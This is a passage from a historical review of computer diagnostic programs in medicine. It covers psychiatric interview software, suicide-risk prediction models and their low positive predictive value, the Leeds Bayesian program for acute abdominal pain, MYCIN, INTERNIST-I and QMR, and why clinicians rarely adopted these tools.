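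Few psychiatrists adopted the programs. In *An introduction to computer diagnosis in psychiatry* (1994), Morgan and Sireling reviewed DIAGNO's successors and found that some were reliable, saved time and pleased patients, but that hardly anyone used them except the teams that had written them. Morgan and Sireling suggested that this was because clinicians lacked computers at work. That was probably part of the reason, but clinicians who had already done the interview and the ratings also had little to gain from a program whose diagnoses matched theirs about as often as a colleague's would.

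### The computer asks the questions

A program could save more of the clinician's time by doing the interview. In 1966 the physician Warner Slack and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin described a computer that took medical histories directly from patients. Slack and the psychiatrist Maxie Maultsby later built a psychiatric version, which Spitzer and Endicott describe. The patient sat at a screen and answered most questions by pressing one of four keys, for "Yes", "No", "Don't know" and "Don't understand". Unlike a paper form, the program could follow an unusual answer with further questions on that point.

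The programmers made the computer's replies cheerful. When a patient denied a serious problem, the screen might show "Gee, I am glad to hear that." At the end the computer printed a summary for the physician. One summary listed three suicide gestures and included a recommendation to ask about a self-inflicted injury. Psychiatric patients, and medical patients whose doctors had asked for a psychiatric opinion, generally liked the procedure. Their therapists said the summaries alerted them to topics they should ask about. These opinions do not show that the computer's histories were more accurate than a clinician's.

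The four keys were a compromise. A group at Stanford under the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wanted patients to answer in their own words, but in 1975 its interviewing program still needed a person to translate each answer into a code. The group's separate psychotherapy program processed typed sentences without a translator by scanning them for preprogrammed keywords.

Suicide risk gave researchers an outcome they could check without a second psychiatrist's opinion, which DIAGNO had lacked. In 1973 John Greist, a psychiatrist at Wisconsin, the engineer David Gustafson and their colleagues reported on a computer interview for suicidal patients. The program summarized each patient's condition and used a mathematical model to predict whether the patient would attempt suicide. The model drew on what they called a "subjective" data base, presumably clinicians' estimates of how strongly each fact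 pointed to an attempt. If so, the model combined opinions by a formula, much as Wittman's scale had done for electroshock.

They gave the interview to 22 patients, who preferred it to talking to a physician. In a separate study of past cases, the computer predicted suicide attempts more accurately than clinicians did. Time's *A computer may know* describes a comparison with therapists' predictions in 72 cases, in which the computer correctly identified three patients. According to a 1974 report, the program was better than experienced clinicians at recognizing patients who would make an attempt and slightly worse at recognizing those who would not. A method that gives more warnings tends to show this pattern even if it is no better at telling the two groups apart. For that reason, and because there were so few attempts, the Wisconsin results were only promising.

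In a later and larger study, *Assessment of Suicide Risk by Computer-Delivered Self-Rating Questionnaire*, Levine, Ancil and Roberts had 102 patients who had harmed themselves answer a computer's questions and then see a psychiatrist. The computer predicted suicidality better than the psychiatrist did. Patients' personalities also affected how ill they seemed to the psychiatrist, a bias that fixed questions avoid. Morgan and Sireling suggest that patients may not feel judged by a computer. They also report that patients whose depression had severely slowed them down got falsely low scores on one such program, an error that any clinician in the room would have caught.

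Greist still saw a role for the clinician. *Predictive Value of Baseline Electronic Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (eC-SSRS) Assessments*, on which he later worked, recommends a systematic computer interview followed by a clinician's own questions.

### Predicting suicide in large populations

Even a small study of suicidal patients can include some who attempt suicide, but deaths are much rarer. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) followed 4,800 people admitted to a Veterans Administration hospital, whom researchers had rated on most of the measures then thought to predict suicide. Many of the measures correlated with later suicides and attempts, but the researchers failed every time they tried to use them to identify which patients would harm themselves.

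Researchers have since had far more data and newer methods. Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, pooled 102 models from 86 papers, covering 20 million people and nearly 107,000 suicides. They measured accuracy by the odds ratio, which is the odds of suicide in the group rated high-risk divided by the odds in everyone else.

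| Method | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical judgement | 4.7 | 2.1 to 10.9 |
| Machine learning | 11.6 | 6.0 to 22.3 |
| All models | 7.7 | 6.7 to 8.8 |

The methods ranked in the order Meehl would have expected, but their intervals overlapped and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The comparison also gave the formulas an advantage over the clinicians, because Corke and colleagues excluded tests on new cases and included only exploratory models, which were scored on the same data they had been fitted to. Among the models that did not use machine learning, those with more risk factors did no better than those with few.

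A model can have a good odds ratio but a poor positive predictive value, which is the share of people rated high-risk who die by suicide. Pooled across all methods, the models identified 44% of the people who died by suicide and correctly gave a lower rating to 84% of those who did not. Among veterans, about three in 1,000 psychiatric hospitalizations are followed by suicide within a year of discharge. Applied to 100,000 such discharges, a model with those rates would give the following result.

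| | Suicide within a year | No suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk | 132 | 15,952 | 16,084 |
| Rated lower-risk | 168 | 83,748 | 83,916 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

The positive predictive value is 132/16,084, or 0.8%. The model wrongly rates about 121 people as high-risk for each person it correctly rates as high-risk, and more than half of the deaths occur in the lower-risk group. This is an extreme form of Meehl's base-rate problem. For half of the high-risk ratings to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only about one in 750 of the people who survive, instead of one in six.

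Kessler, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization*, built a model for the US Veterans Health Administration that did somewhat better. They used records of 391,018 admissions between 2010 and 2013, with thousands of variables on diagnoses, prescriptions, past suicidal behaviour and the patient's neighbourhood. They fitted the model to the earlier 70% of discharges and tested it on the rest. When it compared a patient who died by suicide within a year with one who did not, it rated the first as the higher risk about 74% of the time. Of the 5% of patients it rated as being at highest risk, 1.2% died by suicide in that year.

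Kessler and colleagues think such a model is good enough to be useful. Intensive support after discharge, with frequent contact and follow-up of missed appointments, appears to prevent suicides, but there are not enough trained staff to offer it to everyone. Depending on the length of the prediction period, the 5% of patients ranked at highest risk accounted for 22% to 32% of the suicides. Staff who followed the ranking would therefore reach four to six times as many people in danger as staff who chose patients at random. Nearly all the patients they called would have survived anyway, but an unneeded phone call does little harm.

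The objections are also serious. Between 68% and 78% of the suicides happened outside the top 5%, so a hospital that attended only to the top 5% would miss most of the people who were going to die. The model also ranks patients by risk and not by how much they would benefit from help, and the patients at highest risk may not be the ones who would benefit most. Corke and colleagues quote earlier reviews which found that the simpler risk scales "are not clinically useful". In 2022 Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence told clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide after self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment.

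A positive predictive value of 1.2% may be enough to justify giving patients with a high rating extra phone calls on top of ordinary care, but it could not justify detaining them. Using a low rating to send a patient home is even harder to defend, since 168 of the 300 people who died in the example above had a low rating.

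## The Leeds program for acute abdominal pain

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, chose sudden abdominal pain for a diagnostic program partly because an operation usually reveals the cause. Psychiatrists had no such independent check on their diagnoses. Abdominal pain was also common, and seven diagnoses covered about 97% of the patients at his unit. *Biomedical Informatics for Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems* dates the program, AAPhelp, to 1971.

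Surgeons can operate on these patients too late or too readily. If they wait too long, an inflamed appendix may burst (perforate). *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) gives death rates of 1.7% for patients with a perforated appendix and 0.3% for those without perforation. If surgeons operate too readily, they open the abdomen and find nothing that needed surgery, which they call a negative laparotomy. About half of the patients turn out to have "non-specific abdominal pain", which mostly means pain that goes away without anyone finding a cause.

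### From a form to a probability

A doctor recorded the patient's history and examination on a form with the same questions for every patient, and a research assistant entered the answers into the computer. The program compared them with the records of earlier patients and printed a probability for each of the seven diagnoses. Its method was actuarial, based on counts of how often each finding had occurred with each disease. It contained none of the medical reasoning that programmers wrote into MYCIN and other rule-based programs a few years later.

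Such counts are of little use if doctors mean different things by the same word. Hasman writes in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the group checked how consistently doctors interpreted each item, dropped the items on which they differed widely and defined the rest precisely.

To combine the findings, the program used Bayes' rule. Meehl's brain-damage example had applied the same rule to a single test result. For three findings, the Leeds version is

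probability of a disease = P × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ / (the same product, summed over all the diseases)

where P is the disease's base rate and p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of patients with that disease who have each finding.

Take an invented group of 300 patients, 100 with appendicitis and 200 with non-specific pain, which is close to the ratio in Leeds.

| Finding | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
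| Pain has moved to the lower right | 60% | 20% |
| Pain when the doctor suddenly stops pressing (rebound tenderness) | 80% | 20% |
| Muscles tense over the painful area (guarding) | 60% | 15% |

For a patient with all three findings, the rule multiplies the shares. This gives an expected 100 × .6 × .8 × .6 = 28.8 such patients with appendicitis and 200 × .2 × .2 × .15 = 1.2 with non-specific pain. The probability of appendicitis is therefore 28.8/30, or 96%.

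This multiplication is correct only if the findings are independent among patients with the same disease. Rebound tenderness and guarding probably are not, because inflammation of the abdominal lining causes both. Suppose that guarding occurs only in patients who also have rebound tenderness. Then 60% of the appendicitis patients and 15% of the others have both signs, whereas multiplication gives 48% and 3%. The correct numbers are 100 × .6 × .6 = 36 and 200 × .2 × .15 = 6, so the probability of appendicitis is 86%. The program counts nearly the same evidence twice, so it puts the chance that such a patient does not have appendicitis at one in 25 instead of one in seven.

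The error does not affect the hit rate here, because appendicitis is the more likely diagnosis either way. It matters more when the findings conflict. If the patient's pain has not moved but the other two signs are present, the program gives an 80% probability of appendicitis, when the correct figure is 50%. A surgeon who would operate at 80% might well wait at 50%. Liu and colleagues note that statisticians call this method "naïve" or "idiot's" Bayes, and that logistic regression can allow for the overlap between findings.

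### The Leeds trial

From January to December 1971, de Dombal's group tried the program on 304 emergency patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds, and they published the results in the *British Medical Journal* in 1972. The program used the information that the registrar, a surgeon in specialist training, had collected on first seeing the patient. The researchers withheld its answer from the surgeons to avoid influencing treatment.

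| Source of diagnosis | Patients | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| House surgeons (the most junior) | 266 | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 304 | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 304 | 79.6% |
| Program | 304 | 91.8% |

If anything, the scoring put the program at a disadvantage. Senior clinicians often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The program's 25 errors also included eight patients whose disease was not on its list and two for whom the doctors could not agree on what to enter.

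The program did especially well at separating appendicitis from non-specific pain. It identified 84 of the 85 patients with appendicitis and wrongly diagnosed it in six of the 149 with non-specific pain. The senior clinicians identified 75 and wrongly diagnosed it in 27 with non-specific pain. The surgeons performed more than 20 negative laparotomies and delayed six necessary operations by over eight hours. The group calculated that following the program blindly would have led to six negative laparotomies and no delays for patients with appendicitis.

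The Leeds researchers compared the computer to a stethoscope, whose evidence a doctor may disregard, and insisted that it did not take over the doctor's role. But they had tested it against the surgeons, so the trial could not show whether surgeons would do better with its help. In Goldberg's study, judges had seen the answers of a rule more accurate than they were and still overruled it.

Some researchers hoped to avoid collecting records of hundreds of patients by asking experienced doctors how often each finding occurs in each disease. The Leeds group tried this, and Hasman reports that its program became significantly less accurate when it used such estimates instead of real counts. Since the arithmetic was the same, this was a direct comparison between an actuarial method and an automated clinical program, and the actuarial method was more accurate.

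Dawes had found that rough weights do nearly as well as carefully fitted ones, but the same was not true of rough frequencies. A likely reason is that Bayes' rule multiplies frequencies together. If a doctor thinks that 1% of patients with non-specific pain have a certain finding, but the true figure is 5%, this mistake makes the odds of appendicitis five times too high for every patient who has the finding.

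### The surgeons improve

In a longer series of 552 patients, which ended in August 1972, the program diagnosed 91.5% correctly and the senior clinicians 81.2%. The surgeons improved markedly during the trial. The share of appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and negative laparotomies dropped sharply. After the trial ended, both figures moved back towards their old levels.

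If the surgeons were still not seeing the program's answers, as in 1971, its advice cannot explain the improvement, but the form might. Hasman reports that clinicians did better when they used it, probably because they collected more of the relevant facts. A tired doctor can forget to ask where the pain began, and an empty box on the form is a reminder. The surgeons may also have done better because they knew someone was counting their mistakes. Their relapse suggests they had not permanently learned to diagnose better.

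Later studies usually introduced the form and the program together. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) reports on 1,196 patients in the hospital's emergency department. Doctors used a structured case sheet to diagnose each patient before the computer did.

### Eight centres

The largest test involved more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients at eight British centres. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) compared 4,075 patients seen before the system was introduced with 12,662 seen afterwards. By then the program ran on desktop computers and drew on the records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries.

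| | Before | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendices that had perforated | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Operations on emergency-department patients with non-specific pain | 9.5% | 5.6% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance. Part of the rise in first-diagnosis accuracy came from doctors recording a diagnosis more often, because a missing diagnosis counted as an error and the share of missing diagnoses fell from 14% to 2%. Among patients with a recorded diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%, a gain of 14 points, compared with 20 points among all patients.

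The surgical results are stronger evidence of better diagnosis. Surgeons can reduce perforations by operating sooner on everyone, but they will then open more healthy abdomens. Here negative laparotomies also fell, from 313 a year to 174, which suggests that the doctors had become better at identifying which patients needed surgery.

The program itself was much less accurate than it had been in Leeds. Its most probable diagnosis was correct in 68% of the 5,739 cases in which doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. Including the cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter would raise this to just over 70%. That was still well above the accuracy of the doctors, who were more junior than the Leeds registrars, before the system was introduced.

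### Form, feedback or computer

At four of the centres, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into four groups to find out which part of the system was helping. All used the form, and some also had the computer, regular feedback on their own accuracy, or both. Beforehand, 45.7% of first diagnoses had been right. Accuracy rose to 56.7% with the form alone and 64.8% with the form and the computer. With feedback as well, every hospital averaged at least 68%. Adams and colleagues concluded that the forms and the computers had contributed about equally.

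Liu and colleagues report that Friedman and Wyatt, two specialists in medical computing, reanalysed the data and reached a very different conclusion. Friedman and Wyatt attributed 14 points of a 27-point improvement after six months to the form, 13 to the feedback and only one to the computer's advice. (The parts add up to 28, presumably because of rounding.) The two analyses may disagree because the benefits overlap. A doctor who already receives regular feedback may have less to gain from the computer than one who has only the form.

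Goldberg's judges had gained little from feedback, but they had no way to gather more facts. A surgeon who learns that he keeps missing appendicitis can examine the next patient more carefully, and the form also helps during the examination. Meehl had expected machines to be better at combining facts and had left much of the gathering to people. De Dombal built his program to combine facts, but a good part of its benefit seems to have come from helping doctors gather them.

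Every group in the 1986 study used the form, and the only comparison was with an earlier period, so the form's effect could not be separated reliably from other changes over time. A better design would randomly assign some doctors to use the form and others to use blank paper. To isolate the effect of the computer's advice, all the doctors would fill in the form and enter the answers, but only half would see the result. Researchers would have to randomize doctors rather than patients, because a doctor who has used the form will remember its questions when seeing later patients. If colleagues are likely to copy one another, researchers would have to randomize whole hospitals instead. Either design would need a large number of doctors or hospitals.

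Only one trial of how the aids affected patients met Liu and colleagues' standards. It randomly assigned groups of doctors to four conditions and covered 5,193 patients. Doctors without aids admitted 42.8% of their patients to hospital, while those with one or more aids admitted 34.2% to 38.5%. The form alone reduced admissions almost as much as the computer did. The trial found no evidence of a difference in perforations or negative laparotomies, for which the earlier studies had reported striking results. Its lead author, the surgeon J. Wellwood, had helped run the 1986 study. He and his colleagues now urged the health service to consider using the forms routinely.

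Liu and colleagues estimate that a paper checklist is 100 to 900 times more cost-effective than the computer. They seem to have compared the price of a handheld computer, £70 to £450, with that of a sheet of paper, about 50 pence. But a hospital can use the same computer for hundreds of patients, so paper's real advantage must be far smaller. Paper is still the cheaper way to get most of the benefit.

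Structured forms do not always improve diagnosis. *Impact of Clinical Experience and Diagnostic Performance* (Laurell, Hansson and Gunnarsson, 2015) found that at a Swedish hospital, the preliminary diagnosis was right for 54% of 3,073 patients whose details doctors recorded on a structured form, compared with 58% of 790 patients the year before. Perhaps these doctors filled in the form for the researchers and did not let it guide their questions.

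### Away from Leeds

The program's worst results came from Scotland. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested it on 6,962 cases at three hospitals. It was right 48% to 59% of the time, and an amended version 56% to 62%, while the clinicians were right 65% of the time. Sutton concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. These figures did not justify buying the program, but Sutton's conclusion goes slightly too far, because a less accurate program can still help doctors if its mistakes differ from theirs.

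Decision tools for abdominal pain have generally performed best at the hospitals that developed them. Liu and colleagues compared studies by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times higher in studies at those hospitals than in studies elsewhere. A drop of that size would reduce a tool's accuracy from 90% to about 76%, both in patients with appendicitis and in those without it. Tools also performed better when their developers ran the evaluation.

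One reason is that hospitals see different mixes of patients. In a worldwide sample that Liu and colleagues reproduce, 2,895 patients had appendicitis and 3,507 had non-specific pain. In a British emergency-department sample, the numbers were 187 and 532. Suppose a patient's findings are twice as common in appendicitis as in non-specific pain. If these are the only two diagnoses considered, the probability of appendicitis is 62% with the worldwide base rates and 41% with the British ones. A program that used the worldwide base rates in the British department would diagnose such patients with appendicitis and be wrong more often than not.

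Hasman adds that doctors elsewhere interpreted the form's terms differently, which could make the program dangerous until they were trained. They also had to judge which patients to enter, since the program could choose only from its own list of diagnoses. Attempts to add gynaecological disorders and other conditions made it less accurate.

### Why few hospitals kept it

Sutton wrote in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) that "today it is little used". Time was one obstacle. Hasman puts the desktop version at five minutes a case, far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day. Even in the 1986 study, which had staff to help, doctors ran the program themselves in only 44.5% of the cases where they were supposed to, and research assistants ran it in another 30%. Almost a third of the users who answered a survey complained that the program took too long when they were busy, although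 nearly all wanted it to be more widely available.

Doctors also won't spend five minutes getting advice unless they feel they need it. Hasman describes a study in which junior doctors in an emergency department were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses and treatment plans, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were right. He concluded that such programs would spread only as part of a system in which doctors already record their patients' data.

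The form can be used without such a system, but it has since become part of one. *Computer-generated structured electronic medical records are preferable to conventional medical records* describes records that guide the doctor through the facts needed to diagnose abdominal pain, and cites a 1976 study in which structured forms improved diagnostic accuracy.

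## MYCIN, INTERNIST-I and the criticism of the computer as oracle

The Leeds program stored counts of past patients but no medical reasoning. In the 1970s two American groups tried to put a specialist's reasoning into a computer. At Stanford University, the physician and computer scientist Edward Shortliffe and his colleagues wrote MYCIN, which recommended antibiotics for serious infections. At the University of Pittsburgh, the physician Jack Myers and the computer scientist Harry Pople built INTERNIST-I, which they intended to cover all of internal medicine. Researchers called such programs expert systems. Both were automated clinical programs, because their rules came from what experts believed and had read rather than from recorded outcomes.

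### A rule in MYCIN

Doctors who suspect meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, often have to start treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism. They judge which organisms are likely and choose drugs that cover them. MYCIN did this with several hundred if-then rules. One of them runs roughly as follows:

If the organism is gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

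The 0.7 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). The expert who supplied the rule chose it to express how strongly they thought the evidence supported the conclusion, without a count of how many such organisms turn out to be streptococci.

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer, a method programmers call backward chaining. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that reach a conclusion about identity and checked their conditions. If a condition was the conclusion of other rules, it checked those rules first. Otherwise, it prompted the doctor for the information.

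Suppose the doctor is certain that the organism is gram-positive and round, but puts only 0.8 on its growing in chains. All three conditions must hold, so MYCIN takes the weakest, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

If a second rule supports streptococcus at 0.4, it closes 40% of the remaining distance to certainty:

0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.74

Each step was a readable rule, so the program could also print its reasons. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) wrote that it could explain its recommendations and answer questions about its reasoning.

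The Leeds group had found that doctors' estimates made their program less accurate than real counts did, and MYCIN's certainty factors were all estimates. But MYCIN's task tolerated more error, because one drug may cover several organisms and several rules may point to the same drug. In one test case, for example, MYCIN would have treated for meningococcal meningitis even if the doctor had missed the purple rash that is a strong sign of it, because the patient's age and spinal fluid already suggested the disease.

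### Ten cases of meningitis

An earlier test of MYCIN, on blood infections, was not blind, and the specialists who judged it disagreed about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) reported a stricter test. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, including tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial infections. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student read a summary of each case and prescribed treatment. They could use any reference book and take as long as they liked. MYCIN worked from the same summaries. The treatment each patient had actually received was included as a tenth prescription.

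Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then evaluated the prescriptions. For each case, they wrote their own and rated the other ten, without knowing that a computer had written one of them. A prescription counted as acceptable if the evaluator thought it equivalent to his own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which most evaluators accepted the treatment | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
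|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Treating physicians | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialists (range) | 42.5% to 62.5% | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating, 52 out of 80, but the best faculty member was only two ratings behind. The prescribers as a whole differed significantly, as would be expected of a group that included a student. The significance test seems to have used each evaluator's total for each prescriber as its unit of analysis. If so, it shows how far another panel would probably agree about these prescriptions, but not how MYCIN would do on another ten patients. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation.

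MYCIN's score depended a good deal on the evaluators' preferences. In the three cases where it failed to win a majority, it had prescribed penicillin alone. For one of these patients, four evaluators also chose penicillin, while the other four rejected MYCIN's choice because they wanted a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism. No prescription could have satisfied everyone, so the 65% score understates how well MYCIN did.

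The last column compares the drugs with the organism that the laboratory eventually found, so it does not depend on opinion. However, a prescriber can easily do well on this standard by giving many drugs. The treating physicians gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN prescribed more selectively without missing any organism that needed drug treatment.

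In this design, evaluators judged both the physicians and the program, so either could score higher. The tests of DIAGNO had used the competing clinician's answer as the criterion.

Five of the seven treatable organisms that prescribers missed were in one case of tuberculous meningitis. The patient had had headaches and other neurological symptoms for a week before admission, which was a subtle clue to the disease. MYCIN checked such risk factors every time. But the summary already included this clue, so the test could not show whether a busy doctor using MYCIN would have asked the patient about it.

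### Points for and against a disease

Pople began INTERNIST-I by having Myers think aloud over difficult cases, much as Kleinmuntz had done with his MMPI interpreter. Myers recalled in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that people jokingly called the project "Jack in the box". The first version reasoned about the causes of disease, but took exponentially longer as the number of findings grew. The group replaced it with a cruder version that listed the findings for each disease, with ratings.

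*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes three ratings. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly a finding should make a doctor think of a particular disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with that disease have the finding. Fever has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis because most patients with the disease have it, but an evoking strength of 0 because it also occurs in many other illnesses. The third rating, import, is how important it is to explain the finding, regardless of the disease being considered.

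The program turned the ratings into points. The table shows the score for alcoholic hepatitis in an invented patient, based on the program's ratings for that disease. The import of the swollen joints is also invented.

| Finding | In this patient | Rating that applies | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic alcoholism | Present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Tender upper right abdomen | Present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
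| Raised liver enzyme | Present | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Present | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Present | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Recent vomiting | Absent, though usual in the disease | Frequency 4 | −15 |
| Swollen joints | Present, but not on the disease's list | Import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | | +10 |

The program judged this total only against the scores of competing diseases, meaning those that would explain the same findings. It made a diagnosis only if the highest score led by at least 90 points, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease. If the nearest rival here scored −45, the lead would be 55, and the program would ask about findings specific to alcoholic hepatitis. Suppose a biopsy then showed Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein inside the liver cells. Their evoking strength is 3, which adds 20 points.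 If the rival could not explain them and their import was 4, it would lose 20 points. The lead would then be 95, and the program would print its diagnosis, set aside the findings it had explained and start again on the rest, so it could find several diseases in one patient.

The two main ratings came from different sources. Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, explains that contributors took frequencies from published series of patients, while Myers and other senior clinicians supplied most of the evoking strengths. Miller likens evoking strength to a positive predictive value, which depends on the base rate. A rating suited to a referral hospital that sees many rare diseases could therefore mislead a family doctor.

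### Nineteen case conferences

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases from the Massachusetts General Hospital. An expert discussant works towards a diagnosis in front of colleagues before a pathologist gives the answer. Miller and colleagues took 19 cases from 1969, with a total of 43 major diagnoses, and gave INTERNIST-I the findings the discussant had. They compared its conclusions with those of the discussants and the treating clinicians. A diagnosis could be definite, or tentative if it only headed a list of possibilities.

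| | INTERNIST-I | Treating clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses given | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 58% of the diagnoses, clinicians at a famous hospital 65% and the discussants 81%. The journal had printed the cases because they were hard, and the program found only three fewer diagnoses than the clinicians.

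The choice of cases favoured INTERNIST-I, though. Miller and colleagues had looked at 42 cases and rejected 23 because at least one major diagnosis was not yet in the program. They thought it unfair to test the program on diseases it did not include, but a doctor cannot know in advance whether a patient's disease is on the list. They estimated that the program covered 70% to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If it found 58% of those and none of the others, it would find a little over 40% of all major diagnoses.

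Miller and colleagues concluded that INTERNIST-I was not reliable enough for clinical use. Its most frequent fault (six occurrences) was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. One patient had low blood potassium, which can help trigger the mental confusion of liver failure. Because low potassium was listed under that condition, the program treated it as explained and never looked for its cause. The program also could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. It counted related findings twice, such as excess bile pigment in the blood and in the urine, as the Leeds program did with rebound tenderness and guarding.

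### The Greek oracle

A consultation with INTERNIST-I took 60 to 90 minutes. The doctor translated the patient's history into the program's vocabulary of several thousand findings, typed it in, answered questions and waited. Randolph Miller, who had joined the project as a medical student, came to think this effort went into the wrong task. Miller writes that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic abilities when they meet a difficult case, and that they are more likely to be stuck at one step.

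Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, named the older design after the oracle at Delphi because the physician gives the machine the facts and waits for an answer. They thought that this ambitious model was partly to blame for doctors' lack of interest in expert systems. Their argument persuaded Shortliffe, who had developed MYCIN. He wrote in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* that the oracle model wasted physicians' special skill as observers and gave them too little control over how they used the program's knowledge. Meehl had made a similar point about noticing. A doctor who is still doing the diagnosing can take into account an observation that the program's vocabulary has no term for, which an oracle cannot do.

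Miller, Masarie and Myers had already begun to build the alternative, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a desktop computer and used INTERNIST-I's knowledge base. Users chose which of its tools to use. They could ask which diseases resemble gout, or which findings would best confirm a suspicion of lupus. They could also type in their own diagnosis to see what it failed to explain, or enter a few puzzling findings and get suggestions within seconds. For fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and anaemia, QMR listed 135 possibilities, headed by an infection of the heart valves.

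In lecture slides from 2002, *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support*, Miller calls the user the "pilot" and argues that if a program exists to help a doctor, researchers should test the doctor and the program together rather than the program alone. Neither the MYCIN trial nor the 19 case conferences had tested them together.

Goldberg's judges lost accuracy by overruling a rule that was more accurate than they were, which gives some reason to doubt that a human should always make the final decision. INTERNIST-I was not more accurate than physicians, so the argument for leaving them in control of it was much stronger. The final decision should rest with whichever is more accurate at the task, so a better program would reopen the question.

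### Four programs on the market

By the early 1990s doctors could buy several diagnostic programs. *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) tested QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel on 105 difficult cases that ten expert clinicians had written up from real patients. Each program produced a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and so did the experts.

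The proportion of correct diagnoses ranged from 52% to 71% across the programs. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, used the same 105 cases and scored separately whether the right diagnosis was anywhere on the list and whether it was in the first ten. A program could therefore probably earn credit without ranking the right diagnosis first. On average, only 19% to 37% of the suggestions were relevant, and the programs left out more than half of the diagnoses the experts considered reasonable. The journal's editor, Kassirer (1994), gave the programs a C in the title of an editorial, *A Report Card on Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*.

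These results would be poor for an oracle but were more promising for a tool, because each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but agreed were relevant. Berner and colleagues advised that the programs were for physicians who could use the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. But a physician who can reliably do this is probably already a good diagnostician, while a weaker one may follow the wrong suggestion.

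In 1999 Charles Friedman and colleagues ran the kind of test Miller wanted. Physicians and medical students listed their diagnoses for written cases before and after consulting QMR or Iliad. Their lists included the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it, a small gain for the time the consultations took.

### Why few doctors used them

MYCIN never entered routine use, and QMR is no longer sold, partly because the programs were inaccurate. They missed diagnoses, did not cover many diseases and offered long lists of poor suggestions. Several other obstacles would have remained even if every answer had been right.

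Data entry was the most obvious obstacle. Spending an hour or more per patient was not feasible on a ward, since even the Leeds program's five minutes had been too long for a busy doctor. In *Medical diagnostic decision-support systems*, Miller (1994) expected diagnostic programs to succeed where a hospital's computers already held the patient's data, so that the physician would not have to type it in again. Miller also gave social, cultural and financial matters as much weight as technical ones, and warned developers that proving a program worked would not guarantee that doctors accepted it.

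QMR answered simple questions in seconds, but doctors had to learn which questions it could answer. The team gave demonstrations at meetings of the American College of Physicians and found that capable clinicians could not use the program productively after an hour's lecture. They needed to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. Miller suspects that the company that later sold QMR lost its market because it did not train customers well enough.

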